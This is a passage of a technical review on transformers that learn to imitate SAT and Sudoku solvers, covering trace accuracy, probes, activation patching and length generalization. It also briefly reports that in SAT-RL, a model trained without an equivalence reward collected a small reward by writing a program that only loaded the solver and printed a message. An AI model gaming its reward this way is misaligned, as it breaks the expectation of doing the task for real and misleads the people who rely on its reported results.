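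The researchers scored the networks on their answers and on their full traces. An answer is correct if the first `SAT` or `UNSAT` the network writes is right, and a network that reaches its length limit before writing either gets no credit. A full trace is correct only if every token is a legal DPLL step.

Answers were correct on at least 99.1% of formulas for every combination of training and test set. The table shows full-trace correctness, and each figure is based on 10,000 test formulas.

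| Test formulas | Trained on marginal | Trained on random | Trained on skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 variables, marginal | 98.50% | 97.33% | 88.72% |
| 6–10 variables, random | 99.40% | 99.04% | 93.12% |
| 6–10 variables, skewed | 99.38% | 99.16% | 97.72% |
| 11–15 variables, marginal | 98.66% | 97.57% | 86.06% |
| 11–15 variables, random | 98.56% | 97.99% | 91.70% |
| 11–15 variables, skewed | 97.02% | 95.98% | 91.51% |

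The networks trained on marginal pairs produced the most reliable traces on every test set, including those sampled differently from their training data. The networks trained on skewed formulas, where some variables and signs are more common than others, did worst on all of them. They may have come to rely on the skew, or been trained on fewer of the situations that occur in balanced formulas.

This is much better than what Honghua Zhang and colleagues found for BERT, which answered without steps and did badly whenever the sampling changed. The comparison isn't exact, because the puzzles and networks were different. Still, a network that relied on how common certain features are in its training set should have lost far more accuracy.

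### Right answers from faulty traces

The two scores differ most for the network trained on skewed formulas with 11 to 15 variables and tested on marginal ones. It got 99.81% of the answers right but only 86.06% of the traces. Out of 10,000 formulas, that is about 1,394 faulty traces and 19 wrong answers, so at least 1,375 faulty traces ended in the right answer. If a faulty trace led to the right answer only half the time, about 700 answers would have been wrong.

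A harmless explanation is that some mistakes in the steps do not change the final answer. Suppose the network writes a literal as forced when no clause forces it. It then never tries the opposite value and skips part of the search. If the formula has no solution, the skipped part contains none either, and the network still ends with `UNSAT`. If the formula has solutions, the mistake matters only when all of them are in the skipped part. Writing `SAT` too early also does not lower the score if the formula is satisfiable.

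The network may also encode some information about the answer before it writes the steps, and its last token may depend partly on that. The published scores can't separate the two explanations. Breaking down the faulty traces by type of mistake, and by whether the formula has a solution, would help, since mistakes that only skip branches should almost never turn a correct `UNSAT` into `SAT`.

The trace matters more than the answer for anyone using the output. A `SAT` answer is easy to check by substituting the values and seeing whether every clause holds. An `UNSAT` answer has no such check, so the trace has to serve as the proof, and one illegal step invalidates that proof even if the answer is right.

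The stricter score also makes small error rates visible. If traces average 100 tokens, getting 86% of them entirely correct corresponds to an error on about one token in 650. Longer searches give the model more chances to make such an error.

### Whether the trained weights resemble the compiled ones

Pan and colleagues compared the outputs of the two kinds of network, not their weights. Comparing the weights directly would mean little, since the trained networks encode positions differently and the smaller one has only six layers, one fewer than the constructed network. A more useful comparison would test whether both kinds compute the same intermediate quantities.

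The construction suggests where to look in a trained network. In the compiled network, the 0 that closes each clause records the clause's literals, and the last token records the current assignment and whether there is a contradiction. The last token attends to the clauses with one open literal. A linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a network's activations, could test whether a trained network represents the same facts. Changing the activations would then show whether the network uses those facts. Finding none of this wouldn't prove that the network had failed to learn DPLL, because there may be other ways to compute the same steps.

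An easier property to test is that, once the compiled network has finished copying after a backtrack, its next token depends only on the formula and the current state. Two runs that reach the same state by different routes must therefore continue the same way. The standard transformer that Phua and colleagues trained on 3-SAT traces continued the same way in only 71% of such pairs, so training on traces doesn't automatically produce this property.

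That network was much smaller than those of Pan and colleagues, and it trained on 5,000 traces, compared with their 500,000. Its formulas were larger, but a program did the propagation. When Phua and colleagues removed the program, their networks each solved at most a negligible share of formulas. The networks for formulas with 6 to 15 variables do their own propagation almost perfectly, so they may well be closer to the compiled network. However, nobody has reported the same-state test for them.

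The steps leading to a state influenced which variables the standard transformer chose, as well as when it backtracked. When Phua and colleagues gave it a perfect check for dead ends, it still failed on many formulas, while a version that couldn't attend to earlier steps solved all of them with the same check.

### Imitating a solver that learns clauses

DPLL is simpler than the other classic procedure, CDCL, which adds a new clause after each contradiction. In *Large Language Models in SAT Reasoning* (2026), Hyner, Dušek and colleagues tried to teach a transformer CDCL. Their basic solver always picks variables in a fixed order.

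The new part is conflict analysis, which derives the clause to add. In the example, clause C forced x4 and clause D then failed, so the solver combines the two clauses, cancelling x4 against ¬x4, to get ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2. In a longer run, the solver may have to work back through many forced values this way to reach a useful clause.

The researchers recorded a separate trace for each call to one of the solver's three procedures (the main loop, unit propagation and conflict analysis) instead of one long trace. They used 400,000 traces of each procedure, from formulas with 5 to 15 variables. The network was small, with 9.5 million weights and a vocabulary of 88 tokens.

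The network wrote commands to read parts of the state, such as the current assignments, and a program inserted them into the text, so the network didn't have to keep track of the state itself. The training loss excluded the inserted text. The insertions lengthen the traces, which average 2,333 tokens even though each covers only one procedure call.

Each score below is the share of 512 traces that a network trained on all three procedures reproduced token for token.

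| Procedure | 5–15 variables | 16–25 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Main loop | 99.6% | 87.7% |
| Unit propagation | 96.9% | 65.0% |
| Conflict analysis | 94.3% | 47.1% |

Exact reproduction of a trace is a stricter test than the legality of its steps, but a fixed variable order leaves fewer legal alternatives. Conflict analysis was the least accurate of the three procedures at both sizes, and its accuracy fell the most on larger formulas. Training on all three procedures together greatly improved accuracy on the main loop. A network trained on the main loop alone reproduced only 84.4% of its traces at the smaller size.

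Hyner and colleagues don't report what share of formulas the network solves from start to finish, but their counts allow a rough estimate. A formula in the smaller range takes on average 8.2 calls of the main loop, 11.5 of unit propagation and 4.1 of conflict analysis. If errors were independent, the network would make all these calls without a mistake on about 53% of formulas. For the larger range, with about twice as many calls, the same calculation gives practically zero. The share of right answers could be higher, because some mistakes wouldn't affect the final answer.

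In the smaller range this looks much worse than the best DPLL networks, whose traces were legal 97% to 99% of the time. But those networks had at least seven times as many weights, so the gap may be due as much to size as to the difficulty of CDCL.

### Leaving the search to a solver

Other recent work does not have the network carry out the search. For example, ImitSAT, from the previous section, suggests a few guesses to a CDCL solver. Zhang and colleagues trained it only on random 3-SAT, but it also saved work on structured formulas. With five suggestions, the solver needed a median of 0.30 times the usual number of propagation steps on a set of parity problems, and 0.82 times on pigeonhole problems, which ask whether n + 1 objects fit into n places. The reported win rates are multiples of a fifth for the parity set and a quarter for the pigeonhole set, so these sets probably contain only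 five and four formulas.

In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) used a language model with 4 billion weights only to choose variables in a method called cube-and-conquer. The method splits a hard formula in two by setting a variable to true in one copy and false in the other, and repeats this until a CDCL solver can handle the pieces. A good choice of variable makes both halves much easier to solve.

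The model was first trained on 4,332 choices made by a larger model, along with the larger model's written reasoning. A tree search then tried many splits and scored each by how much it simplified both halves, and the model was trained to prefer the better ones. The test used 100 formulas from SAT competitions, with 30 minutes for each attempt.

| Method of choosing the variable | Solved on average per run | Solved at least once in five runs |
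|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 42.8 | 46 |
| The model after training | 47.4 | 53 |
| Best hand-written rule | 51.6 | 53 |

Training helped, but the rule is still better for a single run, as Erata and colleagues acknowledge. The model catches up over five runs because its choices vary more between runs, so it solves different formulas each time. The untrained model solved over 40 formulas per run, so much of the total must come from the CDCL solver. A method that runs a new tree search for each formula did better than either the trained model or the rule, solving 56 per run.

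The model in *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) reads a puzzle in ordinary language, translates it into a formula, and writes a short program that passes the formula to a solver. It does no solving itself. The puzzles come from SAT-Bench, a collection that a language model made by turning random SAT formulas into stories, and each asks whether all the conditions can be true at once.

Training began with 1,260 worked examples and continued with reinforcement learning. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer, lost slightly more than 1 for a wrong one, and got 0 for answering that it didn't know. It earned another point if a solver confirmed that its formula was logically equivalent to the one behind the story. It also earned small rewards for a readable answer and for a program that ran and used the solver named in the task.

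A model with 9 billion weights went from 14.1% of test puzzles to 70.0% after the worked examples and 97.2% after reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 5, a much larger general model from Anthropic, got 93.0%. Sun and Meel also left out parts of the training to see what each contributed:

| Training | Correct answers | Formulas equivalent to the true one |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.2% | 94.0% |
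| Any solver allowed | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| No reward for equivalence | 91.2% | 80.6% |
| No worked examples | 54.9% | 48.1% |

Without the reward for equivalence, the model sometimes earned the small reward for a working program by writing one that only loaded the solver and printed a message. When it could use any solver, over 99% of its calls went to Z3, with almost no loss of accuracy.

As with the DPLL traces, the answers were right more often than the steps that led to them. A wrong formula still gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question about half the time, so 94.0% correct formulas in the first row would give 97.0% correct answers, and 80.6% in the third would give 90.3%. Both are close to the observed accuracy. The last row doesn't fit, probably because that model failed in other ways too.

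The skill partly transferred to Enigmata, a collection of puzzles that require an actual solution. The trained model's score there rose from 33.9% to 59.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.5%. The trained model's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems barely changed, from 86.7% to 88.3%.

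## Looking inside: candidate sets and constraint checks

Pan and colleagues built their compiled DPLL network to store the current assignment at a known place. Training doesn't guarantee this, so to find out what information a trained network stores, researchers have to search its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In Sudoku, candidate sets are the natural thing to look for because naked and hidden singles both follow from them.

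### The digits a network ranks highest

Shah and colleagues looked for candidate sets in the output of their solver-order network. For each empty cell, they put the cell's row and column tokens in the input and took the k digits with the highest scores, where k was the size of the solver's candidate set for that cell. They then measured the overlap between the two sets. If the solver allows 3, 6 and 8, and the network's top three are 3, 8 and 5, the overlap is two thirds.

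The average overlap over all empty cells was 93.19% with 35 cells filled, 94.81% with 50 and 99.37% with 75. Shah and colleagues call this linear probing in their abstract, but they read scores that the network already computes and did not train a probe. The result therefore can't come from a probe that learned Sudoku on its own.

The readout favors the network in other ways. The solver supplies k, so the network never has to indicate how many digits are possible. Only the ranking counts, so a digit with a probability of one in a million still passes as a candidate if it ranks second in a cell where k is 2. Shah and colleagues also included only puzzles that the network went on to solve.

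Some of the overlap would arise without any knowledge of candidates. Random digits would match a share k/9 of the solver's set on average. A network that ranked the correct digit first and the others at random would do better:

| Solver's candidates (k) | Random digits | Correct digit first, the rest random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 100% |
| 2 | 22% | 56% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 44% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 60% |

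Near the end of a puzzle, many cells have a single candidate, and for those cells the overlap only measures whether the network gets the digit right. The figure for 75 filled cells is therefore the least informative. The 93.19% at 35 filled cells is more impressive, because cells with several candidates are common at that stage and the right-hand column shows only 50% to 60% for them.

Even so, a high overlap doesn't require a stored list of candidates. A digit that already appears in a cell's row is never correct for that cell, so any network that predicts digits well will learn to rank it below the digits that are still possible. The overlap was high even in cells that the solver wouldn't have filled yet, which the network wasn't directly trained to predict. But the network receives the row and column tokens before it scores the digits, so it could work out that one cell's candidates when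 needed, without tracking those of other cells.

The overlap also doesn't show which rules the network applies. The solver removes candidates by checking rows, columns and boxes, but also with naked pairs, XY-wings and similar techniques. Shah and colleagues don't report how well these checks alone would match the solver's sets. The network would have to do better than that baseline for the overlap to be evidence that it has learned the harder techniques.

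A list of a network's top digits for a cell is useful only if it rules out some digits. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) tests such lists from a Sudoku network that never trained on a solver's steps. A backtracking program limited to the network's four best digits for each cell solved 754 of 1,000 puzzles, while the network's first choices alone solved 531. As a control, the researchers allowed all nine digits, which lets the program solve the puzzles without the network's help.

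### Reading an Othello board

A more direct method comes from work on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs, and each new disc flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between it and another disc of the same colour. A list of moves shows which squares the players used but not the discs' current colours, which depend on all the flips.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for a network with random weights. It did almost as well when the researchers removed all training games that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings, so it wasn't repeating games from memory.

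They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with 25% on an untrained network.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were classifying discs as black or white. Linear probes that instead classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent were right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with near 75% for black and white. The rules are the same for both players, so the network can use one set of computations if it represents the board from the perspective of the player about to move. A disc's colour then depends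 on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine them.

A successful probe shows that a fact can be read from the activations, but the network may never use it. Both groups therefore edited the activations. Nanda and colleagues added a vector to change one disc from the opponent's to the mover's, then checked whether the network's top moves were the legal ones for the edited board. Scored against that board, the network's moves had 2.72 errors per position without the edit and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues' more complicated editing method gave 0.12.

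This result has held up in later work. *MetaOthello* (2026) found the same linear encoding in networks trained on variants of the rules. Another group, concerned that probes can pick up accidental correlations, used a different method in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) and also found support for an internal board.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual account, in which the network updates its internal board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. Editing the board still changed the moves in those positions, so the network probably has more than one way to find them.

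A probe's score also depends on how much of the answer is obvious from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing it with a floor, the score that a simple description of the input can reach, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello, a baseline that tracks who placed each disc but ignores flips gets about 80% of squares right. Garg's linear probe for black and white discs got 74%, which is below this baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. The probe for the mover's and the opponent's discs got 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

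Weak baselines can make a probe look better than it is. The untrained network in Nanda and colleagues' comparison scored only 34% to 37%, but Li and colleagues had found that always guessing "empty" is right on about 53% of squares.

### Rows, columns and boxes

Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the Othello method to Sudoku. Their network, which trained on traces with backtracking, solved 97.5% of 150,000 test puzzles. They trained linear probes on its activations at `[clues_end]`, the token just before the first move, using 5,120 puzzles, and tested them on another 1,280. A probe gets one vector of 576 numbers as its input. They asked three kinds of question about the board:

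| Question | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | about 80% |
| Is this digit a candidate for this cell? | 729 | 100% in layers 4 to 6 |
| Is this digit present in this row, column or box? | 243 | 100% from the middle layers on |

The probes for candidates and for rows, columns and boxes were scored on whole groups of answers. A cell's candidate set, for example, counted as correct only if the probe was right about all nine digits.

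It may seem odd that the network gives a perfect account of the candidates but not of the clues themselves. The arithmetic explains it. Let R, C and B be 1 if a digit is present in a cell's row, column and box, and 0 if it is absent. The digit is a candidate for an empty cell exactly when

R + C + B = 0.

Otherwise, the sum is at least 1. A linear probe can check whether a sum is below one half, so if linear probes can read R, C and B, they can also read the candidates.

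The digit in a cell doesn't follow from these values. In Norvig's grid, R9C1 holds a 1, so R, C and B are all 1 for the digit 1. They are also all 1 for the digit 4, because row 9 and the bottom-left box contain the 4 at R9C3, and column 1 contains the 4 at R1C1. In many cells only one digit has all three values equal to 1, which may be why the probes reach 80%.

The network can work out what may go in an empty cell without storing which cell each clue came from. A vector of 576 numbers also has room for 243 perpendicular directions but not for 729, so if every digit in every cell had its own direction, some would overlap. This may have encouraged the more compact form.

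The directions that the probes found support this account. Suppose the network stores a cell's candidate information as the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one each for the row, column and box. The cosine of the angle between the directions for two cells should then be the number of regions they share, divided by three. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured the cosines for the same digit at layer 6:

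| What the two cells share | Expected cosine | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| A box, and also a row or column | 0.67 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Only a row, a column or a box | 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.34 |
| None of these | 0 | −0.02 to 0.06 |

The agreement is close, and nothing in the probes' training favoured it. The weights that turn the last layer's vector into scores for the 729 placements have a similar structure. The weight vectors for placements of the same digit in the same row have a cosine similarity of 0.20, which rises to 0.37 if the placements also share a box.

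The representation appears at layer 4. Probes trained on the first three layers failed when moved to later ones, while probes trained on any of layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly on the other three. The probes from `[clues_end]` made more errors as the network filled in the puzzle, but they still scored present digits higher than absent ones, so the directions had stayed the same. Only the cut-off between yes and no was wrong, because the researchers had set it on boards where far fewer digits were present.

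By Garg's standard, the probe scores alone are weak evidence. A linear probe could answer all three questions perfectly from a plain list of the clues. For example, it could tell whether row 3 contains a 7 by adding up the nine entries for a 7 in that row. The floor is therefore 100%, and the network's scores cannot exceed it. The network does, however, gather facts from the separate clue tokens into one vector and sort them by row, column and box.

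A network with random weights might gather some of these facts by accident, as untrained networks do with Othello moves. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't report testing such a network. The sudden change at layer 4 and the pattern of cosines make an accident unlikely, but the test would take little compute.

### Editing the board inside the network

To test whether the network uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 boards and the network's first move on each, such as a 4 at R6C2. They ran the network on each board before and after the move. Then they copied the parts of the later vector that encode a 4 in row 6, in column 2 and in the middle-left box into the earlier run, a technique called activation patching. The earlier run now represents the 4 as if it were already in place, so the network should no longer write it.

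It didn't. The score for the move was 16.8 on average before the edit and fell by up to 24.8 after it. Scores become probabilities through the exponential function, so a fall of that size makes the move practically impossible. The effect depended on the layer that the researchers edited:

| Edited layer (numbered from 0) | Fall in the move's score | Network's top choice changed | New top choice legal on the real board |
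|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 9 to 15 | 95% to 99% | 69% to 72% |
| 3 and 4 | 24 to 25 | 99% to 100% | 73% to 76% |
| 5 to 7 | 19 to 22 | 99% to 100% | 60% to 65% |

Kniazev and Fijalkow emphasize that the top choice changed in 99% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rate was almost as high in the earliest layers, before the stable representation had formed. A large enough disturbance in any direction might change the top choice. The score fell more from layer 3 on, which fits their account better.

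A comparison with random directions of the same size would help separate the two explanations, but the paper reports none. The share of new choices that were legal also has limited meaning, because a move can be legal on the real board but conflict with the edit. For example, an edit that puts a 4 in row 6 should rule out a 4 anywhere else in that row, even where the real board allows one.

The Othello edits passed a harder test, since the new moves had to match the edited board. An equally strict test is possible in Sudoku. Suppose an empty cell in row 3 has the candidates 5 and 8, and the researcher edits in only the false fact that row 3 contains a 5. The cell should become a naked single, and the network should write the 8. If it does, it has drawn the right conclusion from a false fact, which is much less likely to happen by accident than a drop in one score.

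### Attention heads that enforce the rules

Each layer has eight attention heads. At `[clues_end]`, many heads in the middle layers attend mostly to clues from one part of the grid, such as a single box or three neighbouring rows. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured how each head's output directly affects the scores of the 729 placements. For instance, a head that attends to columns 4 to 6 lowers the score of a 7 in every cell of a column that already contains a 7, and raises it in every cell of a column that doesn't.

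They then switched off three of these heads, one at a time, by replacing each head's output with its average over 1,280 puzzles. If a head suppresses illegal digits in its own region, switching it off should raise those digits' scores only in that region.

| Head | Region | Illegal placements in the region | Illegal placements in a similar region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
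| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Box 5 (the centre) | +0.94 | −0.11 |

The last column is a good control because it uses the same head and the same kind of region. An increase of 1.43 multiplies a placement's odds by about four if the other scores don't change. That is noticeable but far smaller than the effect of editing the board directly, probably because several heads cover the same region and can make up for a missing one. The researchers tested three of the network's 64 heads and haven't worked out how a head selects the clues it attends to.

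This network divides the work differently from the compiled DPLL network, where a single head checks every clause for a contradiction.

### Neurons that detect naked singles

The last step is to choose a move. Kniazev and Fijalkow's solver writes all available naked singles, in random order, before it looks for hidden singles. To predict its traces, the network has to recognize which cells have only one candidate left and put them ahead of the others.

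For 98.77% of about 1.07 million naked singles, the correct digit already had the highest score in its cell just before the last layer's small network of 3,456 neurons acted.

Kniazev and Fijalkow then searched the final neurons for ones that respond to a particular cell. For each cell and neuron, they compared the neuron's average activation when the cell had exactly one candidate with its highest average for any other number of candidates. Nearly all the differences were close to zero, but 91 neurons stood out. Of the 81 cells on the board, 71 had one of these neurons and the other ten had two.

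When such a neuron is active, it raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by almost the same amount, about 3.0, and has almost no effect on other cells. It therefore doesn't help choose the digit. Earlier layers have already given the correct digit the highest score in the cell, and the neuron makes the model fill that cell next.

To test this, the researchers took 1,000 boards with two naked singles and switched off the neurons for the cell the network was about to fill. The correct digit's score fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59 on average, while the score of the other naked single rose by 0.66. The second cell is a good control because both measurements come from the same board and run.

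The fall of 11.4 is much larger than the boost of 3.0, but the two figures are consistent if 3.0 is the boost per unit of activation. An activation of about 3.8 would then produce the whole fall.

Neurons don't always have such a clear function. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) examined a transformer that only labels SAT formulas as satisfiable or not, and narrowed part of its computation to 34 neurons. Some of these neurons became less active when a certain assignment satisfied the formula, which contradicts the natural assumption that each neuron simply tests the formula against its own set of assignments.

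### Hidden singles, guesses and dead ends

The naked-single neurons can't account for even the first move in Norvig's hard grid, which is a hidden single and so requires comparing cells. The heads make that easier by lowering a digit's scores in the wrong cells, but nobody has found the part of the network that detects when only one cell is left for that digit.

Choosing a guess also requires comparing cells. Kniazev and Fijalkow's solver picks at random among the cells with the fewest candidates, and the network has to learn to do the same. The candidate probes show that the information needed for this comparison is available, but the researchers haven't traced how the network uses it.

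Backtracking is the least understood part, although it matters most for whether the network can search. After a `[pop]`, the network has to work out which placements are still in effect. The tests on later positions group results by the number of empty cells and don't report positions after a dead end separately, so an average that looks perfect could hide mistakes there.

There is one example of what happens after a failed guess. The network had run out of singles and had to guess between 1 and 5 in R6C7. It tried 5, reached a contradiction and wrote `[pop]`. At the next `[push]`, the probe indicated that 5 was no longer possible anywhere in column 7. After the network wrote 1, the probe showed 5 as possible again.

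The probe's reading at the second `[push]` was wrong as a description of the board, because if 5 can't go in R6C7, it must go somewhere else in column 7. But a temporary signal against 5 would stop the network from repeating the failed guess, and it would do no harm if it disappeared straight afterwards. This explanation is plausible but rests on a single puzzle. The probe may instead be unreliable right after a `[pop]`, since the researchers trained it only at `[clues_end]`. Editing this signal in many puzzles and counting how often the network repeats a failed guess would distinguish the two explanations.

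The network's move may depend on how it reached a board as well as on the board itself, as in Phua and colleagues' test on SAT states. Decoding the board perfectly from the activations wouldn't rule this out, because they can also encode how the network got there.

The findings come from a single trained network and one type of puzzle. Kniazev and Fijalkow say they don't know whether networks of other sizes, or networks trained on traces without backtracking, would develop the same structure. Their definition of a candidate is also looser than that of Shah and colleagues' solver, so the perfect probe scores and the 93% to 99% overlap measure different things. In their definition, a digit counts as long as it is absent from the cell's row, column and box, even if a harder technique would rule it out. A network that has learned naked pairs or XY-wings would have to represent eliminations that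 don't follow from R, C and B, and nobody has looked for them.

### How to show that a network uses a representation

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the Othello evidence into three levels: the network makes legal moves, a probe can decode the board, and editing the board changes the moves. The Sudoku experiments show why baselines and controls are needed as well. For a network trained on traces, a full test could go like this:

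1. Read the output. Force the network to consider each empty cell and record its digit scores. Instead of taking k from the solver, choose a probability cut-off on separate puzzles and count every digit above it as a candidate. Include the puzzles that the network fails, and report cells with one, two and more candidates separately.
2. Set the baselines. Run the same readout on a network with random weights, and calculate what plain elimination would score. For a probe, also train one on the bare list of clues. If that already gets everything right, a high score shows only that the network has collected the facts in one place.
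3. Train the probes at several positions, including some right after `[push]` and `[pop]`. Test more than one description of the board, because the cell-by-cell one was the wrong choice for Sudoku, just as black and white was for Othello. Use pairs of identical boards that the network reached by different routes, and check that the probe gives the same answer for both.
4. Edit one fact and write down beforehand what should follow. Adding a digit to a row should remove it from that row's candidate sets, create new naked singles in some cells and activate the matching neurons. Score the network against the moves that are correct for the edited board, as the Othello researchers did.
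5. Repeat the edit with controls. Push the activations equally far in random directions, and edit a row that has nothing to do with the next move. When switching off heads or neurons, also switch off others from the same layer with similar activity. Then train the network again from different random weights to see whether the same structure appears.

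## Testing on larger and harder instances

A network that writes almost flawless traces at its training sizes may still fail on larger instances, or on harder ones of the same size. Most of the evidence on size comes from SAT, and most of the evidence on hardness comes from Sudoku.

### More variables than in training

Pan and colleagues ran the main experiment on size in 2024. They tested the networks trained on formulas with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables on every size from 4 to 20. Answers were nearly always right at the training sizes, but accuracy fell drastically as the number of variables grew beyond them. Pan and colleagues conclude that the networks hadn't learned a general method for SAT.

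Their scoring counts running out of tokens as a wrong answer, so accuracy can drop well below the 50% that guessing would earn. Counting unfinished runs separately would show how often a network loses track of its steps and never stops, and how often it stops with the wrong answer.

Unfamiliar variable names can't be the cause, since the training formulas already used all 20 names. But a network trained on 6 to 10 variables never had to track more than ten values at once. Larger formulas also produce much longer sequences. The trace lengths below come from the upper limit that Pan and colleagues observed.

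| Variables | Tokens in the formula | Longest trace | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 164–176 | 139 | 315 |
| 15 | 246–264 | 276 | 540 |
| 20 | 328–352 | 485 | 837 |

If a network is trained on formulas with at most ten variables, a 20-variable formula without its solver trace is longer than any complete sequence in the training data.

These networks use rotary position encoding, which makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens, not their absolute positions. At the end of a long trace, the network still has to consult the first clause, which may be more than 800 tokens back. No training example required it to look back more than about 315 tokens, so training did not determine how its attention behaves at longer distances. Attention could fail soon after the distance exceeds the training range, which fits a drastic fall in performance.

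A simple test would be to write every clause of a ten-variable formula twice. This makes the formula as long as one with 20 variables without changing its logic, and any legal trace is still legal. If the network fails on the doubled formula, the cause is the length or the number of clauses, since the search is the same.

### Attention that blurs

More clauses also make it harder for attention to pick out the right one. When there is no contradiction, the compiled network's check for contradictions should attend to the start of the sequence, but a clause with exactly one literal that isn't false scores only half a point less. If the network multiplies its scores by 10, each such clause gets e^−5, or about 0.7%, of the start's weight.

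One clause with a single true literal does no harm, but a formula can have many. Of the seven ways an assignment can make a random three-literal clause true, three have only one true literal. Once every variable is set, about 18 of the 43 clauses in a ten-variable formula are of this kind, and about 36 of the 85 in a 20-variable formula. Together they receive 11% of the attention in the smaller formula and 20% in the larger one.

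This blurring grows slowly, and a small margin offsets it. Raising the multiplier from 10 to 11.4 would bring the leak from 20% back down to 11%, and at 17.5, where the compiled network made no errors on the marginal sets, the leak is only 0.6%. Training doesn't push a network to develop a larger margin than its training formulas require, so blurring may well cause some errors at 20 variables. On its own, it should produce a gradual decline in accuracy.

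### Errors that add up

If a share q of traces is entirely correct at one length and the error rate per token stays the same, a share q^r is entirely correct at r times that length. The network trained on marginal pairs with 6 to 10 variables wrote 98.5% of its traces correctly. Traces at 20 variables are about 3.5 times as long as traces at 10, so at the same error rate about 95% of them (0.985^3.5) would be correct.

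Starting from ten variables is slightly generous, because the 98.5% average includes smaller formulas. The table instead starts from the middle of each training range and uses the ratio of the trace ceilings as r (4.9 for the smaller range and 2.3 for the larger). All the scores are for marginal test formulas.

| Training formulas | Correct traces at training sizes | Predicted at 20 variables |
|---|---|---|
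| Marginal, 6–10 variables | 98.50% | 93% |
| Random, 6–10 variables | 97.33% | 88% |
| Skewed, 6–10 variables | 88.72% | 56% |
| Marginal, 11–15 variables | 98.66% | 97% |
| Random, 11–15 variables | 97.57% | 95% |
| Skewed, 11–15 variables | 86.06% | 71% |

Accumulated errors could therefore spoil many traces from the networks trained on skewed formulas, but they should lower the trace accuracy of the networks trained on marginal pairs by only a few points. The first network's error rate per token would have to be more than nine times its rate at the training sizes to bring its trace accuracy down to 50%. Answer accuracy should fall even less, because many faulty traces end in the right answer. A collapse would need another cause that makes each step less reliable on larger formulas.

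A tester can easily measure how often the network gets a single step wrong by giving it a correct trace up to some point, asking for only the next token, and checking whether that token is legal. Earlier mistakes can't affect the result, so a high error rate at 20 variables would show that the network is failing at individual steps.

### What the theorem explains

Pan and colleagues argue that the failure is consistent with their theorem, since the transformer they construct grows with the number of variables. But the theorem doesn't rule out a single set of weights from working at every size, and the compiled network handled every size from 4 to 20 with the same weights.

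The trained networks also had large enough vectors for the construction. It needs 40 numbers to record a set of literals over 20 variables, and the vectors in the smaller trained network have 512.

A fixed network that stores the whole assignment in one vector will run out of space on large enough instances. A network could instead leave most of the assignment in the trace and look up values when it needs them, though this would take more tokens. The proofs that transformers can simulate a Turing machine work in roughly this way, and they assume that the network's numerical precision can grow with the input.

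The theorem may help explain failures on formulas with thousands of variables, but training is the more likely explanation for the failure at 20. Many settings of the weights produce correct traces for 6 to 10 variables. Some of them would also work at 20, but nothing in the training data favored those.

### Harder puzzles of the same size

Shah and colleagues broke down their Sudoku results by the difficulty rating that came with the puzzles. Their solver-order network solved almost every puzzle with a low rating and about half of those rated between 3 and 3.5. Beam search helped most on the harder puzzles.

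A small drop in the reliability of each move is enough to cause the fall from nearly 100% to 50%. With 50 empty cells, a network that gets each move right 99.9% of the time solves 95% of boards, and one that gets each move right 98.6% of the time solves half.

A likely reason the network fails on the harder puzzles is that they depend more on eliminations, which the traces leave out. The failures don't come from an inability to backtrack, because Shah and colleagues' solver could finish every puzzle in this test without guessing.

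### Puzzles that the solver could not finish

The solver-order network's 87.18% on the 1.9 million puzzles that its solver could finish, and the 67.16% that Giannoulis and colleagues list for it on all 3 million, together imply a score on the rest. If x is its score on the 1.1 million puzzles that the solver gave up on, then

(1.9 × 87.18 + 1.1 × x) / 3 = 67.16,

which gives x ≈ 32.6%. The network would have solved about a third of the puzzles that defeated the solver it learned from.

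Kim and colleagues had tested the network on exactly those puzzles and measured 32.57%, and Giannoulis and colleagues seem to have calculated their figure from that measurement. Putting 32.57% into the formula gives their 67.16% to the second decimal place, even though 1.9 and 1.1 million are rounded counts. The same calculation for the masked diffusion model, which scored 89.49% and 49.88%, gives 74.97%, which also matches their table. Giannoulis and colleagues left that model's score on another test set blank because its code wasn't public, so they probably couldn't have run it. The 67% is sound, but it doesn't independently confirm Kim and colleagues' result.

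| Network | Puzzles the solver finished | Puzzles it couldn't finish | All 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver order, Shah and colleagues | 87.18% | 32.57% | 67.16% |
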